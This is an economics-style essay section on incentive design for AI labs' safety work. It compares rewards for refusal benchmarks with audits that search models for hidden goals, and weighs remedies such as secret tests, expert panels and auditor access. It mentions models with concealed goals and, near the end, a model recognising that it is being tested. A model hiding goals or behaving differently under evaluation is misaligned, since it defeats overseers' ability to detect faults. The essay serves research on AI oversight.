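| Use of $1 million | Benchmark only | Benchmark and expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| Audit that raises the experts' mark by 30 | 0 | 3 points |
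| Audit that raises the experts' mark by 10 | 0 | 1 point |
| Lower price | 2 points | 2 points |

The lab chooses refusal training if the agency scores only the benchmark. When the agency adds the expert review, the lab chooses the audit if it expects the audit to raise the experts' mark by more than 20 points. If the audit is likely to raise the mark by only 10, perhaps because the experts struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one, the lab's best option is to cut its price and do neither kind of safety work. Splitting the points between the benchmark and the review can therefore reduce total spending on safety if the reviewers don't recognise good work.

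These are predictions, since no lab has published how it divides its money when it prepares a bid. They also describe where new money goes, and new spending crowds out work on hidden goals only if the lab takes people or computing power from the team doing that work.

The incentive also depends on the number of buyers, because a price cut helps with only one contract, while a lab can use the same safer model in every bid. If ten agencies used the split formula, $1 million of refusal training would earn 1.5 points in each tender, while cutting all ten bids by $1 million each would cost $10 million. A benchmark that many agencies share can therefore create a much stronger incentive than its weight in any one tender suggests. An audit has the same advantage if each agency's experts give it credit.

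Points affect the outcome only when bids are close. A lab that is 2.5 points behind could win the benchmark-only tender through refusal training, but under the split formula it would need the successful audit instead. A lab that is 10 points ahead or behind has no reason to spend money on either, so a tender may redirect a great deal of effort at two evenly matched labs and none at a third that is far ahead or behind.

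The experts would also have to decide what to do when an audit finds a hidden goal. If they lower the lab's mark because its model had a serious fault, the lab would have scored higher by not looking. The audit earns its 3 points only if they reward the lab for searching well and reporting what it found.

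## Ways to reward safety with less distortion

One remedy for narrow scores is for an agency to split its safety points between a benchmark and an expert review. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several others, but much of the case for them is theoretical, and the best experiments involve teachers and civil servants rather than AI labs.

### Weaker rewards

The simplest remedy is to tie less of the reward to the score. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how the American retailer Sears did this. Sears had paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. It abolished the commission in 1992, after California officials had prepared to close its repair shops across the state.

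Baker and colleagues also calculate how much weaker the reward should be. Suppose that on half the days an hour's effort raises the score by twice as much as it raises the value of the work, and on the other half it doesn't raise the score at all. The score is right on average, but a worker who knows which kind of day it is will work too hard on some days and too little on others. The best bonus per point is the full value of the work divided by one plus the variance of the ratio of score gained to value added. That variance is 1 here, so the best bonus is half the full value.

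If rewards for safety are weak, a lab may do very little safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that agents do some useful work even without incentives. If labs don't, dropping a score would let them neglect safety without anyone noticing.

The seriousness of this objection depends on how much the lab itself values hidden-goals work and refusals work. The table varies that value for the invented lab with *g* = 0.5, counting a unit of hidden-goals work as worth three units of refusals work.

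| Lab's own value per unit of safety work | Safety benefit, no reward | Safety benefit, reward of 0.5 for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

A public leaderboard offers every lab the same reward, which helps at labs that hardly care about safety but does harm at those that care a good deal. Without the leaderboard, though, customers could no longer spot a model that answers almost any harmful request.

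A minimum standard might work for both careless and careful labs. If customers insist on a 90% refusal rate but pay nothing extra for a higher one, a careless lab has to improve, while a lab already at 95% has no reason to take anyone off work on hidden goals. The Texas schools offer some support, because pressure to escape the lowest rating helped pupils but pressure to reach a higher one did not. The standard has to be low enough that careful labs pass it easily, or they will move staff to meet it.

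Strong rewards are also safer when the agent bears the long-run consequences of its choices. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare two kinds of fast-food restaurant. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants under a chain's brand, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. A manager with a large sales bonus might let the kitchen deteriorate, but a franchisee who did that would lose money later. Labs are more like the managers, because they might never pay for most of the harm from a hidden goal. Strict liability would make them more like the franchisees, and customers could then reward refusals strongly with less risk to other safety work. This would work only if the lab could afford the damages, which it probably couldn't after a large enough catastrophe.

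### Separate teams and limits on moving people

An employer can also give measured and unmeasured work to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer with two equally able workers and many small tasks, some easier to measure than others. They find that the best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other worker the rest, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload. The first worker can respond fully to the rewards because they have no poorly measured task to neglect. The two should never share responsibility for a task, because both would bear the risk of its noisy score.

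A lab could apply this by tying its refusals team's pay to results and giving its hidden-goals team a fixed salary. But separating the teams fails if the person in charge of both is rewarded for the results of only one. The ten-person safety team already had separate groups, and the head of safety still moved two people when the refusal score fell.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of outside activities suggests another safeguard. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the alternatives. Suppose an hour of an employee's main work is worth 10 to the employer, and *t* hours on a side project are worth 16*t* − *t*² to the employee. The employee works on the side project until another hour of it is worth less to them than the reward for an hour of the main job.

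| Reward per hour of main work | Hours on side project | Average value of those hours | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 12 | Allow the project |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | Ban the project |

The project is the same in both rows, but the employee with the weaker reward spends too long on it. This is why Holmstrom and Milgrom expect tighter restrictions on people whose work is hard to measure, such as bureaucrats, than on salespeople who earn commission. They also assume that a complete ban is easier to enforce than a limit. An office can forbid personal phone calls, but it would have trouble limiting them to 2% of working hours.

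The equivalent at a lab would be a rule against borrowing staff from the hidden-goals team to improve a benchmark score, even for a few weeks. Unlike a personal phone call, extra work on refusals benefits the lab, so this rule has a downside. It could leave refusals understaffed in an emergency, and managers would be tempted to make exceptions.

Some tasks can't be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a factory worker who can always work faster by taking less care. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may similarly change how it behaves elsewhere, so the people training it have to watch for side effects, which are hard to measure. Separate teams may also lose the benefits of shared tools.

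Customers have little influence over how a lab divides its safety work because they can't see who works on what. They can separate the search for hidden goals in models from the lab's other safety work more reliably by paying an outside organisation to do it, as long as the lab gives that organisation enough access.

### Expert judgement alongside scores

People who know the work well can notice things that a score leaves out. In the working paper that discusses Sears, Baker and colleagues describe Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment manufacturer. It paid workers for each item they made, but about half of a typical worker's pay came from a yearly bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. The company's workers earned about twice the manufacturing average and were more than twice as productive.

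An employer can also use judgement to correct a score instead of adding to it. If the employer doesn't specify how much the score counts, it can ignore a high result that it suspects the worker got by gaming. A customer could do the same with a lab whose refusal score jumped after the test questions leaked.

No court can enforce a promise to reward good work if only the employer's opinion determines whether the work was good, so the employer can always claim to be disappointed and keep the money. In Baker and colleagues' model, workers believe the promise only if the employer would lose more from their future lack of cooperation than it would save by withholding the bonus. The less the employer cares about future profits, the smaller the bonus it can credibly promise. In one of their examples, an employer that discounts future profits by 5% a period can promise the ideal bonus, one that discounts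 them by 7% can promise about 89% of it, and one that discounts them by 10% can't promise any bonus.

A good benchmark can destroy this trust. In the journal version of the paper, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) report that a sufficiently effective contract based on objective measures can make every contract based on judgement unworkable. Suppose an agency promises a lab $5 million a year if experts approve of the lab's search for hidden goals. After all payments, the arrangement is worth $10 million a year to the agency, while a contract based only on a benchmark would be worth $4 million. If the agency breaks its promise, it saves $5 million once, but the lab won't trust it again, so it is left with the benchmark-only contract and loses $6 million in every later year. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth $60 million today, so the agency pays. Now suppose a better benchmark makes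 the benchmark-only contract worth $9.8 million. The yearly loss falls to $0.2 million, worth only $2 million today, so the agency would do better to break its promise. The lab can work this out too, so it stops preparing for the experts' review.

The opposite can happen when the score is too poor to support a contract by itself. Adding the score then makes the relationship more valuable and the promise of a bonus more believable. Baker and colleagues think this helps explain why Lincoln Electric could offer such large discretionary bonuses.

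*Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity* (Andrabi and Brown, 2022) directly compared judgement with test scores as a basis for teachers' raises. The trial randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to one of three pay schemes. Some schools gave every teacher a 5% raise. In the others, raises ranged from 0 to 10% and depended on either a manager's rating or pupils' progress in tests. The two performance schemes had the same distribution of raises, so only the basis for them differed.

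Both kinds of performance raise improved test scores by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the flat raise, but they affected teaching differently. Teachers whose raises depended on tests spent 0.76 minutes of a 20-minute observation on test preparation, compared with 0.14 minutes under the flat raise, and they yelled at pupils more. Their pupils reported less love of learning than pupils whose teachers were rated by managers, and were more likely to want to change schools.

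The trial provides weaker evidence that scores do harm than that judgement works better than scores. On the overall measure of pupils' social and emotional development, the two performance schemes differed by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only weakly significant, and neither differed significantly from the flat raise.

Andrabi and Brown found no evidence of favouritism, but the quality of the managers mattered, and they couldn't detect any effect of ratings under the worst fifth. Managers could also judge teachers narrowly. They had set goals for each teacher before the trial, and where those goals emphasised test scores, tying raises to the manager's rating was worse for pupils' social and emotional development.

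These managers knew their teachers' work well. They observed each teacher's lessons nearly five times a year, about twice as often as American principals do, and spent about a third of their working hours managing staff. Experts who grade an AI lab from published documents and a survey know far less about the lab's work. A panel that met regularly with the lab's researchers would come closer to what the Pakistani managers knew, but even a good manager would struggle to tell whether a search for hidden goals had missed one.

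Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that firms respond to favouritism by making pay depend less on performance and by using bureaucratic rules to allocate rewards. Checking up on supervisors doesn't easily solve the problem, because it can turn them into "yes men". An expert on a safety panel might have similar trouble being impartial if they hope to work for the lab they are judging or used to work for its rival.

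Relying on managers' judgement also encourages lobbying. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that employees waste time trying to influence managers who have discretion over decisions that affect them. Organisations can reduce this waste by limiting that discretion, but then they lose some of the benefit of the managers' judgement.

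Hiding the evaluator's identity may be a better solution. In *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, de Janvry, He and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 3,785 junior civil servants in rural China. Each had two supervisors, and the researchers randomly chose one to be the evaluator. A good evaluation could lead to a permanent job. The researchers told some of the civil servants who their evaluator was at the start of the year, and didn't tell the rest until the end.

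Civil servants who knew which of their two supervisors would evaluate them got better assessments from that supervisor than from the other. They also put more effort into the tasks the evaluator had assigned, which is effort substitution toward a person rather than a score. When they didn't know which supervisor was the evaluator, the gap between the two assessments disappeared and performance improved on several indicators.

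Baker and colleagues suggested something similar for university promotions, where a committee of several people with different biases is harder to please than one professor. Whoever runs a safety rating could draw reviewers at random from a large pool and keep their names secret until the grades are published. This would work less well if most of the pool had the same blind spot. For example, if every reviewer favoured the same method of finding hidden goals, a lab could please them all by using it.

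### Paying for people, computing power and access

A principal who can't measure results may still be able to pay for the inputs that produce them. Holmstrom and Milgrom give an example from the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz. People with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, and an insurer can't easily see how careful they are, but a government can subsidise fire extinguishers.

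The equivalent for a lab would be funding for researchers who study hidden goals, or for their computing power. The table shows the effect on the invented lab with *g* = 0.5, again valuing a unit of hidden-goals work at three units of refusals work.

| Payments to the lab | Refusals work | Hidden-goals work | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 per unit of refusals | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
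| The same, plus 0.25 per unit of hidden-goals work | 1.17 | 0.67 | 3.17 |
| The same, plus 0.25 per unit of any safety work | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

A subsidy for hidden-goals work that is half the size of the refusals reward returns that work to its original level, and refusals work stays well above where it began. If the funder can't distinguish the two kinds of work and subsidises both, hidden-goals work recovers only half of what it lost, and the subsidy costs three times as much.

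These figures assume that a funded researcher does the work the funder is paying for. Paying for inputs does not work when a lab can supply the input without the effort. A lab could give staff who work on refusals a new job title, or assign its least able researchers to the subsidised team. It could also take the money for three new researchers and move three of its existing ones to other projects. A funder can guard against this last problem by paying only for staff above the number the lab had before, but it would need honest staffing records for several years.

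Customers could avoid some of these problems by paying more for a model if the lab lets outside auditors study the model's internal workings, read training records and interview staff. Customers can verify this access more easily than the lab's effort on safety, because the auditors will say if the lab turned them away. But access is of little use without competent auditors, and a lab might still steer them away from its most worrying results.

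### Hidden and randomised tests

If a lab doesn't know which tests its model will face, it has a reason to prepare for more of them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer who cares only about its score. Each knows some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will choose the tests, the developer builds its model, and the evaluator then runs the tests.

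If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that when the evaluator doesn't know every task, no fixed set can guarantee the best model for society, however the evaluator combines the results. This is because there is always a possible task outside the set that matters enough to make another model better for society than the highest-scoring one.

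Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tests secret and draws one at random. The developer then does best by improving its expected score across all the tests it thinks the evaluator might have. This gives it a reason to prepare even for a test that the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer thinks it possible. For example, manufacturers might have protected passengers earlier if the crash-test institute had kept secret which side of the car it would test.

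The effect of a secret test depends on what the developer believes it covers. Suppose customers offer the invented lab a reward of 0.5 for each point on a secret test, and the lab believes the test will cover hidden goals with some probability and refusals otherwise.

| Lab's estimate of the chance that the test covers hidden goals | Refusals work | Hidden-goals work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
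| 10% | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| One in three | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A one-in-three chance of being tested for hidden goals is enough to keep a lab's work on them at the level it would have without any reward. But secrecy makes no difference if the lab is certain that nobody can test a commercial model for hidden goals, which is close to true at present. Secret tests are therefore more promising for properties that evaluators could test but usually don't, such as whether a model refuses requests that are cleverly disguised or written in less common languages. They also can't encourage work on dangers the lab hasn't thought of.

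Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss from a single random test cannot exceed a limit set by the mismatch between what the developer expects to be tested and what matters. A lab that expected mostly refusal tests would still work mostly on refusals.

A single randomly chosen test also gives a very noisy score. Drawing more tests each round reduces the noise but reveals more of the evaluator's tests to the developer, who learns over repeated rounds which tasks can be safely neglected. In Truong and colleagues' model, the upper limit on the resulting loss grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tests the developer has seen and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, this fraction after ten rounds is 9% if the evaluator draws 4 tests a round and 44% if it draws 32.

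The evaluator can counter this by adding tasks it had missed, which it might learn about from users' reports of failures or a systematic review of its coverage. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, and an evaluator that began with tests for only four of eight skills. The loss kept growing without these corrections, but when they were made regularly it rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tests each round and rarely adding new ones, which Truong and colleagues point out is how many benchmarks work.

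The simulation shows how the mechanism behaves under the modeling assumptions, not how labs respond. It gives each model a fixed capacity to divide among skills, so getting better at one always means getting worse at another. Adding tasks is also slow in practice. HELM, a collection of benchmarks run by Stanford researchers, added only about 20 tasks in five years.

Outsiders can't check whether a secret test is fair or even sensible. Secrecy also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is unfamiliar.

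### Better weights

Most benchmarks give every question the same weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to work out what the weights should be when a lab responds to them. The lab chooses how much effort to put into activities such as collecting training examples, each of which may affect several test items. The best weights are

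*v* = (*M* + *r*Σ)⁻¹*Mw*

Here *w* lists how much society values improving each item. *M* describes how easily the lab can improve the items, including how work on one affects the others. Σ is the noise in the scores, and *r* is the lab's dislike of risk. The formula starts with *w* and reduces the weight on items with noisy scores and items that are hard to improve.

This is easier to see with a single item. If *x* is how easily the lab can improve it and *s*² is the variance of its noise, the best weight is

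*v* = *xw* / (*x* + *rs*²)

If *w* is 1 and *rs*² is 0.5, an item that is easy to improve (*x* = 2) gets a weight of 0.8. An item that is hard to improve (*x* = 0.5) gets 0.5, because rewarding it would expose the lab to a lot of risk for little progress. Without noise, both would get a weight of 1.

When every valued property has a noiseless item, the best weights simply equal society's values, even if the properties compete for the lab's effort. This is no longer true if one property has no item. Suppose refusals have an item and hidden goals don't. Maximising Haupt and colleagues' measure of social benefit with the second weight fixed at zero gives

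*v*₁ = (*M*₁₁*w*₁ + *M*₁₂*w*₂) / (*M*₁₁ + *rs*²)

*M*₁₁ is how much refusals improve for each extra unit of weight on them, and *M*₁₂ is how much that weight changes progress on hidden goals. If refusals and hidden goals compete, *M*₁₂ is negative and the best weight on refusals falls.

For the invented lab with *g* = 0.5, *M*₁₁ is 1.33 and *M*₁₂ is −0.67. If society values both properties at 1 and there is no noise, the best weight on refusals is 1 when hidden goals have their own item and 0.5 when they don't. The second value is the same as the best reward in the multitask model. Without that item, the best weight falls to 0.25 if society values progress on hidden goals at 1.5.

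That makes the advice hard for a benchmark designer to follow. Most designers report an average whose weights add up to 100%, so if refusals are the only item, they get all the weight regardless of what happens to hidden goals. The designer can't halve what a lab gains from better refusals, because customers decide how much a point is worth to the lab. The designer could at least tell customers that the benchmark doesn't cover hidden goals and should have less influence on what they buy.

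Haupt and colleagues also collected data on items from existing benchmarks, which test capabilities such as mathematics and common sense rather than safety. They valued each item using a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. Every mathematics item they examined scored lower on both counts than at least one item about general knowledge. They estimated that fine-tuning a model on example answers was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, and that items best improved by longer initial training typically cost 29 times as much to improve. Giving every item equal weight would therefore tend to steer labs towards the items that fine-tuning can improve.

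The data were enough to identify weak items but not to calculate the best weights, and they came from models far smaller than the ones frontier labs sell. For safety, the hardest number to supply would be *w*, because someone would have to decide how much progress on hidden goals is worth compared with progress on refusals. Researchers disagree about this more than workers disagree about whether AI should schedule their meetings.

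### Choosing between the remedies

The head of a lab can reduce the distortion by separating teams, a government by funding researchers or requiring access for auditors, and the publisher of a rating by changing its weights or keeping its reviewers anonymous. A single customer can do much less, because even if one buyer in ten ignored refusal scores, the lab would keep about nine tenths of its reason to raise them.

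| Remedy | What the principal must know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker rewards | Whether the lab would do safety work unprompted | A careless lab neglects safety and nobody notices |
| Separate teams, with a ban on borrowing staff | Which tasks can be separated, and who does them | A manager rewarded for one team takes people from the other |
| Expert judgement | Enough about the lab's work to recognise quality | Favouritism, lobbying, shared blind spots and broken promises |
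| Paying for people or computing power | What the lab would have spent anyway | The lab relabels staff or withdraws its own money |
| Paying for auditors' access | Whether the auditors are competent and saw what they needed | The lab steers auditors away from bad results |
| Secret or random tests | What the lab believes might be tested | The lab learns the pattern, or knows that a property can't be tested |
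| Better weights | The value, noise and ease of improvement of each item | A property without an item gets no weight |

Some of these remedies work better together. Auditors with good access can give an expert panel evidence beyond the lab's own documents. Secret tests depend on the lab believing that someone could look for hidden goals without warning, and these auditors might persuade it of that. Other remedies undermine each other. A panel whose members change at random may have less reason to protect a reputation for keeping its promises, and a much better public benchmark might lead customers to stop paying for the panel.
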